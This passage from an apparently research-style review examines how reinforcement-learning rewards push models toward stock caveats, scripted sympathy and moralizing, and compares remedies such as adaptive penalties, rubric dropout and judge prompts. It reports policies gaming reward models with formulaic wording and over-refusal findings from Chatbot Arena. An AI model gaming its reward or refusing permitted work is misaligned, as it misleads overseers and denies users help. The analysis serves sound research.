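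The evidence is weaker for the late lectures and reassurances. All four penalties from steps 162 to 182 in the table targeted infrequent behaviors that disappeared within a few steps. The average of four hits could come from more common habits. A comparison at the end of training would also miss a replacement that spread around step 150 if a new penalty had removed it by step 190. A developer could find such a replacement by comparing the two runs just before each penalty took effect, as the curves for "Okay" allow.

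A third possible cause of some repeated entries is that the duplicate check covers only penalties still on the list, so a dropped penalty can be added again if the habit returns. In the story experiment, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and again at step 45.

Most of the list is probably old habits that were found late, though a few entries near the end may be small replacements. But a formula can also survive without ever getting a penalty. Baldo and colleagues print four pairs of replies to show the improvement. The better replies begin with "That sounds lovely", "That makes a lot of sense", "Got it" and "I'm glad you have prayer", and each follows with a question for the user.

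These replies are much better than the ones they replaced. When a user says that irritation "kinda took over", the model trained without penalties recaps the user's week, suggests three exercises and asks two questions. The model trained with Dynalize asks what it looked like in the moment. Still, "Got it" serves the same purpose as "Okay", and the penalty for filler was broad enough to cover it. A user who talked to this counselor every day might well start to expect a short acknowledgment followed by a question, though four published examples are too few to show how common that pattern is.

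### Why not fix the reward model?

If a reward model favors stock openings, the obvious fix is to train it not to. Baldo and colleagues could try this because they had a list of the exploited habits and thousands of replies containing them. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored high on the original reward model, while the other triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model.

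During policy training, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing. The two reward models predicted held-out preferences almost equally well, at 78.48% and 78.61%, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed this problem. Adding Dynalize to the new reward model again improved the results.

At least six of the 15 faults found in this run closely match ones from the first 20, including stacked questions, long restatements and unrequested explanations of the evidence, although the researchers describe the two sets as mostly different. The new pairs therefore did not fully remove even the preferences they targeted.

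One new fault is almost the opposite of the old ones. The proposer found replies such as "Night." and "Talk soon.", which ended a conversation without acknowledging anything the user had shared. The corrective pairs had taught the reward model to prefer replies without padding, and the policy may have learned to satisfy that preference with replies of a word or two. This is the study's clearest sign of a replacement formula, and it followed a change to the reward model rather than a penalty.

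### How far the result carries

The counseling experiment relied on private conversations and a proprietary reward model from one company, Sword Health, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly. The same model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties, played the patients and rated the conversations. To check for bias, the researchers had two other models rate the same conversations. Both rated Dynalize higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points.

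The tasks are also narrow. Every training example was either a counseling reply or a short story, so repetition is fairly easy to spot in a sample of 32. An assistant that answers questions about cooked rice, sore wrists and withheld deposits may repeat a disclaimer in only one kind of conversation, and the proposer could go a long time without seeing it twice.

All 20 counseling penalties are for something a reply adds or overdoes, and none is for leaving out something the user needed. This did no visible harm in the experiment, where the score for ethical and professional conduct rose. In a general assistant, the proposer might mistake a necessary warning for a stock caveat if it appears in several high-scoring answers. The proposer is instructed to return an empty list rather than penalize genuine quality, but a developer could also show it warnings that experts have marked as needed.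 As a similar precaution, *MetaRubric* (2026) keeps the original rubric's requirements when it revises items in response to the policy's errors.

Baldo and colleagues compared changing penalties with no penalties, but not with fixed penalties, which is the comparison that matters most for this remedy. To find out whether updating the penalties helps, they would need to train a third model against all 20 from the first step. If it did as well as the model with changing penalties, a developer could run Dynalize once and reuse the list, although the retraining experiment suggests that the list would need at least some new entries whenever the reward model changed.

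### Adding rubric items during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) does compare its method with a fixed list, though for rubrics. The method pairs an answer from the current model with one from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new items. After eight such comparisons and a check for duplicates, each question has about eight extra items.

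They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics alone, with a fixed set of general requirements, or with items added during training. The table shows win rates in percent on two benchmarks of everyday requests. The middle column corrects for the tendency of longer answers to win.

| Rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written items only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
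| With fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With items added during training | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The new items raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.6 points, but by only 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of the gain apparently came from longer answers. The fixed requirements did just as well on the length-adjusted win rate. On Arena-Hard, updating beat the fixed requirements by 2.7 points.

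The method probably favors added content too much to be a good remedy for stock wording. Its instructions call for items with positive weights. An item can still reward the absence of something, such as "avoids over-specification", but only 7.69% of the changes fell into the group that includes resistance to gaming. Many others rewarded more evidence, organization or practical detail. For one chemistry question, a new item required hazards and safety protocols at every step of the synthesis. That makes sense for a chemist, but a similar item on a cooking question could create the caveats a developer wants to remove.

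If both versions of the model open with the same sympathetic sentence, comparing them reveals no difference and produces no item. Dynalize partly shares this limitation because its proposer looks for faults that separate high-scoring replies from low-scoring ones. Both methods could miss a formula that the model already used everywhere before training, so the developer still needs the baseline counts from that point.

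### Scoring a random part of the rubric

The easiest way to avoid training against a fixed rubric is to use only part of it at a time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30–50% of the items at each training step. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable, and changes the selection the next time the question comes up. The aim is to stop a stock pattern from earning its point every time.

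They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science rubrics, then had a stronger judge score the answers on separate benchmarks. For the largest model, the average score late in training was:

| Training rubrics | Full rubric at every step | About half the items dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the items dropped. With the full rubric, answers late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Output stayed more varied in the models trained with dropout. All but one of the setups had only one training run, so the small medical gain could be due to chance.

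The context-awareness items come closest to measuring whether an answer fits its reader. Dropping half the items raised the share satisfied from 31.3% to 44.0% in the largest model, but only from 34.0% to 34.5% in the second-largest.

Dropping rubric items at random can't make a stock sentence lower an answer's score. A longer version of the wrist rubric has two items that reward stock wording. Suppose four answers are equal except that one includes the two stock sentences. If each item has an even chance of being dropped, at least one of those two items remains in three steps out of four on average. In those steps the stock answer gets the same advantage as before, +1.73. In the other steps all four answers tie. The stock answer never scores below the plain ones, so the policy still learns to use the stock sentences, about a quarter more slowly.

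The method works better when answers differ in many ways. An answer that is better on ten items will usually keep its lead when some items are dropped, while one that is better on a single item will often lose it. Overlapping items weaken this effect. If one item covers empathy and another covers acknowledging feelings, dropping each half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues tried dropping similar items together, which raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

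A developer who combines dropout with negative items should be careful about which items are dropped. If a step drops the penalty for stock sympathy but keeps the item for showing concern, it rewards stock sympathy again. If a step drops the item for a necessary warning, it no longer rewards the policy for including that warning. The researchers mention exempting some items from dropout as a possible extension, and the items for needed warnings and the penalties for known formulas would be good candidates.

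### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, object that methods of the first kind react only to faults the policy has already produced. Their method, RubricArmor, searches for faults beforehand. One language model writes an answer meant to satisfy every item in the rubric but still fail the user. A second model judges, without seeing the rubric, whether the failure is real and serious. If it is, a third model revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if it lowers the bad answer's score. This can continue for seven rounds.

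The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.09% of the time, against 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics written in one attempt. Policies trained on them came first in 13 of 15 comparisons and still led on the measures that adjust for length and style. On a set of difficult health conversations, communication scores rose for all three models tested, for example from 52.70 to 56.34 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

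When the first model only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.69%, barely above that of the original rubrics. Developers can therefore expect much less improvement from asking a model to criticize a rubric in the abstract than from testing the rubric with an actual answer.

In its published form, RubricArmor would probably leave most stock caveats unpenalized. Its second model accepts a fault only if it substantially harms the answer, and one needless sentence about consulting a professional rarely does. RubricArmor also examines one answer at a time, so it can't detect repetition across answers. A developer could instead have the first model try to satisfy the items for care and caution using only sentences that would fit any question on the subject. Whenever such an answer earned full marks, the rubric would need an item specific to the user's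 case. The developer could then use Dynalize to look for habits that nobody had thought to test.

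## Instructing the judge to penalize formula

The penalties described so far each subtract a set number of points from an answer. A developer can instead have the judge give each answer one overall grade, with a prompt telling it to mark answers down for needless disclaimers, lecturing and stock sympathy.

The judge then weighs each fault against the rest of the answer. The developer doesn't have to calculate a minimum penalty, and three disclaimers before the advice can lower the score more than one at the end. But nobody knows in advance how large the penalty will be, or whether there will be one. If the judge gives an answer a 7 both with and without a stock disclaimer, the instruction has had no effect. Such ties are likely when the judge grades in whole numbers.

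### A sample instruction

| Sentence in the judge's prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "Grade the answer from 1 to 10 by how much it helps the person who wrote this message." | Asks for a single grade and ties it to one reader, so that the judge doesn't reward a general idea of a good answer. |
| "Lower the grade for a disclaimer or referral this person does not need, moral advice they did not ask for, or sympathy that would fit any misfortune." | Describes the three faults, because "formulaic" alone leaves the judge to guess. |
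| "Do not lower it for a warning about a danger that the message makes plausible, however ordinary the wording." | Protects warnings such as the one about rice left out overnight. |
| "If the answer lacks such a warning, grade it no higher than 4." | Keeps an answer from avoiding the penalties by warning nobody. |
| "Give no credit for sounding responsible or caring." | Counters a preference the judge may already have. |

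In 2022, Anthropic's researchers added an early instruction of this kind, a principle against choosing answers that are "too preachy". It included no exception for warnings people need.

### What judges favor without instructions

The last sentence of the sample addresses a gap between judges and users that Pasch (2025) found in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*. The data came from Chatbot Arena, where people see two models' answers to their question and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same 49,938 pairs, and used a trained classifier to sort the answers into five types. An *ethical refusal* declines the request on legal, moral or safety grounds, and a *technical refusal* cites something the model can't do. A *disclaimer* raises the same kind of concern, but the model then attempts the task.

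Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. Part of that difference arises because the judges declared far fewer ties, which raised the win rate of ordinary answers too. The number of wins per loss is a fairer comparison:

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
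| Technical disclaimer | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Ethical refusal | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Technical refusal | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Refusals won less often than ordinary answers with users and with both judges, GPT-4o and Llama. The type that did worst was ethical refusals with users and technical refusals with both judges. The pattern held after Pasch adjusted for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of the competing answer. With those adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama.

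Ethical disclaimers are closer to stock caveats, and the judges were no more lenient toward them than users were. In one example, a model says it does not encourage gambling, then supplies the requested betting formula. After the same adjustments, a response with such a disclaimer lost about 6 points with users, 5 with GPT-4o and 11 with Llama. So the study gives a developer reason to suspect that a judge overrates moralizing refusals, but not that it overrates every caveat.

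Pasch suggests that judges trained to be safe treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behavior, but the data show only the judges' choices, not their reasons. Users aren't always right either, since someone who wanted help breaking into a computer will naturally vote against the model that refused. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), a companion study of the users' votes, found that people minded refusals less when they were detailed and closely related to the request. A developer could therefore tell the judge to prefer refusals that address the request, without telling it to prefer fewer refusals.

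Votes also don't show what users do next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched chat logs for near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. Kireyev says the method would also work for hedging. A developer with its own logs could use it to check whether stock caveats make users leave before telling a judge to penalize them.

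A caveat can occasionally lead a judge to approve an answer that should have failed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu prompt that asked how to run a deepfake advertising campaign using a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model listed the steps and added a short section on ethics. The judge found the answer acceptable because it discussed ethics. This is only one case, but it's a good reason to tell judges not to give answers credit for sounding responsible.

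### Style, length and hedging

Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with ethics, and these can raise or lower a stock sentence's score. *Judging the Judges* gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullets and similar formatting. Its bias score is the share of choices for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. The score was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

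When judging pairs in which one answer was a padded copy of the other, Llama 3.3 70B favored the padded copy (+0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12). *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, found that when people considered two answers equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. So with many judges, a needless sentence may raise the grade simply by making the answer longer.

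Clear criteria may reduce this effect. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges used a rubric to grade answers from two models, which averaged about 230 and 520 characters per answer. The models' average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868 respectively. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but apparently because they covered more of the rubric. A judge that gives only an overall grade has less to keep it focused on content.

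LLM judges often penalize hedging. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. They rewrote the better answer to sound less certain and the worse one to sound more confident, while trying to keep the content the same. With the rewritten answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 5.9% of its originally correct choices wrong, o4-mini 10.3%, and Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically to judge, 68.4%. An earlier study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), also found that such wording distracts judges.

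This makes "mark down disclaimers" a risky instruction for some judges. Moonshot AI warns that such rules can favor overconfident answers, and the risk is greater with a judge that already favors them. The sample instruction therefore avoids the word "hedge".

Zhou and colleagues also tested emotional tone, which changed 5.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices and 51.4% of Prometheus-7B's. But their example of emotional tone is an answer that calls a fact "wonderful and exciting", not one that expresses sympathy. No study from 2026 seems to have measured how a current judge's grade changes when a developer adds one stock caveat or one sentence of sympathy to an answer. Most of the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer has to test its own judge.

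### Whether instructions correct the judge

Telling a judge to be strict is not enough to remove its biases. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges grade answers from 1 to 10, then changed only the surface of the answers. A strict prompt lowered the average grade from about 8.5 to 5.5, but the pattern of biases remained. Lowering every grade by three points has no effect on training with GRPO.

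One of their edits added a statement resembling a stock sentence, such as "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined," to otherwise unchanged answers. Even with the strict prompt, this raised the grades given by the small judge Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 0.78 points. Stronger judges were less affected. GPT-4.1's grades rose by an average of only 0.02 points across the favorable edits that tended to inflate scores.

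Asking the judge to reason step by step somewhat reduces its bias toward formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, the bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A fuller method combined reasoning with five scored criteria and showed the judge each pair in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% but also raised its formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who checked only overall agreement would have missed the increase in bias. The paper recommends telling judges to disregard formatting but does not test that instruction.

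A judge told to penalize formula must also be able to recognize it. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people, including writers, linguists and philosophers, what makes a text "slop", a common word for low-quality AI writing. The researchers turned the answers into a guide to seven kinds of fault, including irrelevance, poor tone and repetitive or templated structure. Three professional copy editors used the guide to label news articles and short answers to questions.

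The editors labeled about a third of the texts as slop. GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, given the same guide, labeled only 3–8% as slop. The models flagged 8–12% of the texts that the editors had labeled as slop, and their agreement with the editors was no better than chance.

The editors hardly agreed with one another either. Their pairwise agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it would be unfair to blame the models for failing to reproduce an overall verdict that people don't share. The editors agreed much more about which passages were bad. In the articles, 64–80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's.

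The researchers also asked GPT-5 about one kind of fault at a time, and it found something wrong in 80% of the articles, compared with the editors' 82%. Its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.83, which Shaib and colleagues take as broad agreement about which articles contain slop. But a judge that flagged 80% of the articles at random would have a precision of about 0.82 and a recall of 0.80. GPT-5 also highlighted only about 3% of the text the editors had marked. So there is little sign that the narrower questions helped it find the faults the editors found.

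Judges do better when the fault is easy to define. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three judges to check whether a model had added a warning about sensitive content to a translation or summary. The judges agreed substantially (κ of about 0.75–0.80), though they may share mistakes. They could not consistently tell whether a model had sanitized the text.

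Giving the judge examples probably helps too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of the reasons models give for refusing, gave GPT-5.5 the instructions written for human labelers and 25 worked examples. The model's labels showed moderate to high agreement with people's on 100 other cases. The study found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds and shift the blame to the user, so its labels come close to covering preachiness.

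Together, these results favor describing each fault concretely and showing the judge examples. They don't show that a judge can weigh a fault sensibly after finding it. It is much easier for a judge to notice a referral than to know whether the reader needs it.

If instructions aren't enough, a developer can train the judge. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one had the feature the judges were biased toward. They report that the biases fell and the judges kept most of their general ability. For caveats, the training pairs would also have to include some in which the answer with the caveat is better, or the judge would learn that caveats are always bad.

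### Repetition and shared habits

A judge that reads one answer at a time misses repetition across answers, just as the raters in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues did. Repetition is especially easy to miss when the stock wording includes a personal detail. Suppose a user writes that her cat Biscuit has died, and the assistant begins, "I'm so sorry about Biscuit. Losing a companion like that leaves a real hole." A judge has no reason to mark this down, because it refers to the cat and a friend might say it. But if the assistant tells the next user that it is so sorry about his job, and that losing work like that leaves a real hole, it is reusing the same opening and changing only the details.

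The developer can add the model's most common openings to the judge's prompt and update the list during training. The judge would then penalize "leaves a real hole" as a habit, but it would do so even where the phrase was exactly right, much as Dynalize's judge penalized every "Okay".

The other limit is that the judge may have the same habits as the policy. Developers often use models from the same family for both, and a judge that would itself open with stock sympathy may not penalize it. The evidence on whether judges favor answers from their own family is mixed, and *Judging the Judges* found no consistent preference.

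Using another company's model as the judge may not help much. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the three models came from different developers but mostly followed the same sympathy template. In Pasch's study, OpenAI's and Meta's models were both more lenient toward ethical refusals than users were. The developer can't avoid habits this common by switching to another company's model, so it needs human labels to check the judge against.

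### Testing the judge before training

A good test of the judge uses pairs of answers that are identical except that one includes a stock sentence, which the reader needs in half of the pairs. For example, the developer could add "See a doctor about this" to an answer about a wrist that aches after gardening, where the reader doesn't need it, and to an answer about a wrist that is swollen and crooked after a fall, where the reader does. Because the added sentence is the same in both cases, the judge can't pass by recognizing a phrase and has to read the question.

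Before anyone sees the judge's grades, two experts should independently label the better version in each pair, and the developer should set aside pairs on which they disagree. The judge then grades each version in a separate request, as it would in training. The judge is right if it gives the better version the higher grade. A tie counts as a miss, because it would give the policy no reason to prefer the better version.

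Here are invented results for one judge with three different prompts:

| Judge's prompt | Right on 100 pairs with a needless sentence | Right on 100 pairs with a needed sentence | Right on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about formula | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| "Mark down disclaimers and referrals" | 92 | 48 | 140 |
| The sample instruction | 85 | 90 | 175 |

The short instruction improves the total from 125 to 140, but the judge now fails to reward a needed sentence more than half the time. A policy trained with this judge would learn to leave out necessary advice, such as telling someone with a broken wrist to see a doctor.

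The even split affects which prompt scores higher. If only 10 of the 200 pairs had a needed sentence, which may be closer to real traffic, the same success rates would give the short instruction 90% accuracy and the sample instruction 85%, even though the short instruction is the worse prompt.

The developer also has to check whether the sample instruction did any harm, since the judge was right on 95 of the needed pairs without it and on 90 with it. McNemar's test, which Zhou and colleagues use to compare judgments before and after an edit, suits this purpose because the judge sees the same pairs under both prompts. If $b$ pairs went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

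$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If 7 pairs got worse and 2 got better, the value is 16/9, or about 1.8, so the loss could easily be chance. But this doesn't show that the instruction is safe, because a hundred pairs are too few to detect a loss of five warnings in a hundred. With 500 needed pairs and the same proportions, 35 would get worse and 10 better, and the value would be 12.8.

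Adding a stock sentence makes an answer longer, so the developer should also include pairs in which the added sentence is neutral and about as long. If the judge marks those answers down just as much, it is penalizing length. Other pairs should differ by one factual error. If the judge deducts three points for a stock sentence and one for a wrong dose, the instruction is too strong.

An expert should also read every edited answer, because small edits can change more than the developer intended. Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model recheck their rewritten pairs and discarded those where its choice no longer matched the original human preference. This removed 21% to 42% of the pairs, depending on the type of edit.

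Any examples in the judge's prompt must come from outside the test, as they did in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. The developer should also repeat the test during training with sentences from the policy's latest answers, because a judge that reliably marks down "please consult a professional" may still accept whatever the policy has learned to write instead.

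## Comparing whole answers in pairs

A judge that grades answers one at a time may give the same 7 to an answer with a stock disclaimer and to the same answer without it. If the judge has to pick between the two versions, its choice can depend on the disclaimer.

People comparing whole answers also don't need a list of faults. Suppose a user asks for a note to a neighbor whose tree has fallen on the fence. One answer is a good note, and the other is the same note followed by a paragraph on how conflict can bring a community closer. Few rubrics would have an item for that paragraph, but most people would pick the first answer, and they wouldn't have to explain why. But since people don't have to explain their choices, nobody notices when they pick an answer because they like its formulaic parts.

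### From choices to scores

In its 2022 repair, Anthropic linked scores to preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and underlies most preference reward models. Under this model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)})$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the answers' scores, so it depends only on the difference between them.

If a tailored reply to the father whose dog died scores 1.7 and the stock reply scores 0.9, the gap is 0.8. Since $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, the predicted chance that people prefer the tailored reply is 1/1.45, or 69%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probability of people's choices is as high as possible.

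Even when the formula fits a weak preference accurately, training on the resulting score can produce a strong habit. Suppose raters see pairs that differ only in a sympathetic opening, and 55% of them choose the version that has it. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2. A policy that maximizes this score will use the opening in every answer, not just 55% of them, because the opening adds 0.2 each time. With GRPO, a small gap affects training as strongly as a large one when the answers in a group differ in nothing else.

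The reward model also scores the policy's answers one at a time. Comparisons appear only in its training data, so the data have to contain the right preferences.

### What people's choices reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for those preferences in seven datasets without specifying them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data down into a few recurring features, on the differences between paired answers. A language model then described each feature in words. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, adjusting for length.

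| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 |
| Tulu | Mentions being an AI and its abilities or limits | −20 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Ends with a generic question such as "Anything else?" | +8 |
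| PRISM | Generic emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

These are correlations, and the smaller ones deserve little weight. Only 7 of the 22 Arena features passed the researchers' significance test.

The last row is the best evidence for holistic comparison, because the raters penalized preachiness without being told to look for it. When one user asked for formal outfit ideas, raters chose an answer that suggested a black tuxedo over one that began by declaring that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. Hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain this, since three-quarters of these raters described themselves as center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues think the raters objected because sustainability had nothing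 to do with the question. In the same dataset, answers that gave practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or social critique gained 36 points.

But a reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when someone asks how to insulate a house.

People's choices between answers are a less helpful guide to training out scripted sympathy. PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, shows a mild preference for generic support over advice, so training on it could easily reinforce scripted sympathy. But in Community Alignment, a focus on emotions and well-being counted 5 points against an answer. Developers often mix such datasets, and the result may depend on which one contributes more pairs.

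The Arena figures also show that disliking caution is different from disliking formulaic wording. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, they found that most of the refusals were correct and the winning answer was often unsafe. They reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and it did no worse on other subjects.

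A developer could correct raters' choices about caveats in the same way, by reversing those in which raters rejected a warning they needed. An expert would have to find these choices, because the autoencoder is given only the two answers, without the question, and so can detect a caveat but not whether the user needed it.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, reached similar conclusions using a list of traits. Their measure, *strength*, runs from −1 to 1. It multiplies the trait's agreement with people's choices, beyond chance, by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the two answers. On 10,000 Arena conversations, people favored more confident statements (0.10) and disfavored an avoidant tone (−0.07) and admissions of uncertainty (−0.05). These effects are small, but a model that learned all three preferences would drop useful caveats, such as a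 hedge about a wild mushroom, along with needless disclaimers.

The preference for longer answers also depends on who compares them. In another dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all judged each pair. The strength of the preference was about 0.31 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, so replacing experts with an AI judge would slightly increase the influence of length.

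Some choices may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 analysis based partly on PRISM, gives the example of an ordinary greeting in reply to the message "Hello", which raters scored very differently. Two answers that differ by one stock sentence may often be just as hard to rank. If a developer lets raters declare a tie, they will make fewer choices, but a larger share of those choices will reflect real preferences.

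### How reward models exaggerate

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how far reward models overvalue five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and agreement with the user (*sycophancy*), and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four open reward models and three LLM judges, including GPT-4o, then chose between the same versions.

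The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. They agreed with people much more often about lists. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Part of the cause was in the reward models' training data, where people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. In the rewritten pairs, which isolated each feature, people slightly disliked the five features on average (a mean correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but a reward model favored them (+0.36).

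None of the five features is a stock caveat or scripted sympathy, but vagueness comes closest, because a sentence that would fit any question is necessarily vague. The vague answers in the study made many broad claims without details, for example that exercise "supports health", and the reward models often preferred them to specific answers.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer people had rejected. They then trained the models further on these *counterfactual pairs*, mixed with ordinary Arena data.

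| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement rose for sycophancy and lists because the extra training overcorrected. The models already favored sycophantic answers less than people did and favored lists about as much, so training them against both moved them further from human judgment. A developer should therefore measure how the reward model scores caveats before trying to correct it. If it already undervalues the warning about rice left out overnight, training on pairs that penalize caveats will make the error worse.

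The counterfactual pairs also set a good answer against a worse one with added jargon, so the reward model could often rank them correctly by the quality of the advice, without learning to discount the jargon. For stock wording, comparing the same answer with and without the sentence would probably work better, as long as the version with the sentence should win in some pairs. The developer would still have to keep checking, since the preference model that Baldo and colleagues retrained on corrective pairs remained exploitable.

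### Pairs or single scores

The alternative is to keep scoring answers one at a time. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods using four open models as judges. They took pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic, without changing its facts, and asked the judges again.

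| Change to the losing answer | Verdicts that flipped, single scores | Verdicts that flipped, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier | 9.25% | 35.2% |
| More sycophantic | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The gap was similar for all four judges, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters. In a separate test with instructions that a program could check, adding assertiveness to an answer that broke one or two of the instructions made judges much less accurate when they compared answers in pairs, but hardly affected their accuracy when they scored each answer alone.

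How strongly this counts against pairs depends on what the judge is supposed to grade. Tripathi and colleagues were interested in whether answers followed instructions, so for them a sycophantic tone was a distraction. A developer trying to remove scripted sympathy wants the judge to react to tone, because a method that ignores tone can neither reward nor penalize the scripted answer.

The tie rates show the same thing. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, single scores were identical in 85–93% of cases, while judges comparing pairs declared a tie in only 2–7%. Identical scores give the policy nothing to learn from, so comparing pairs provides more training signal, but this helps only if the judge penalizes the formula. The developer can check by showing the judge each test answer with and without the extra sentence in a single request, including answers that need the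 sentence.

Pairwise choices also fit the Bradley-Terry formula imperfectly. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C, so no set of scores can reproduce choices that break this rule. With other data, Tripathi and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter judge broke it in 10.8% of cases and a 70-billion-parameter judge in 7.6%.

Training experiments have had mixed results. *AIR* (2025) found that a judge scoring single answers produced better preference data than one comparing pairs. *MatrixReward* (2026) found the opposite for a reward that compares pairs of answers on each rubric item. The policy trained with this reward averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks, against 57.86 when the same method scored answers separately. However, some of these benchmarks also pick winners by comparing answers, so they may favor the same answers as a pairwise reward. Neither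 result shows how the choice of method affects stock wording.

Liu and Wang (2026) report the only recent experiment that counts verbal habits, in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on several rewards. Two of these, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, compare answers in pairs. Their own reward, ReVeR, scores each answer separately and runs short programs to check requirements such as word limits. The table covers 541 answers to prompts with checkable instructions.

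| Reward | Answers ending in a summary or self-assessment | Of these, answers claiming to have followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|
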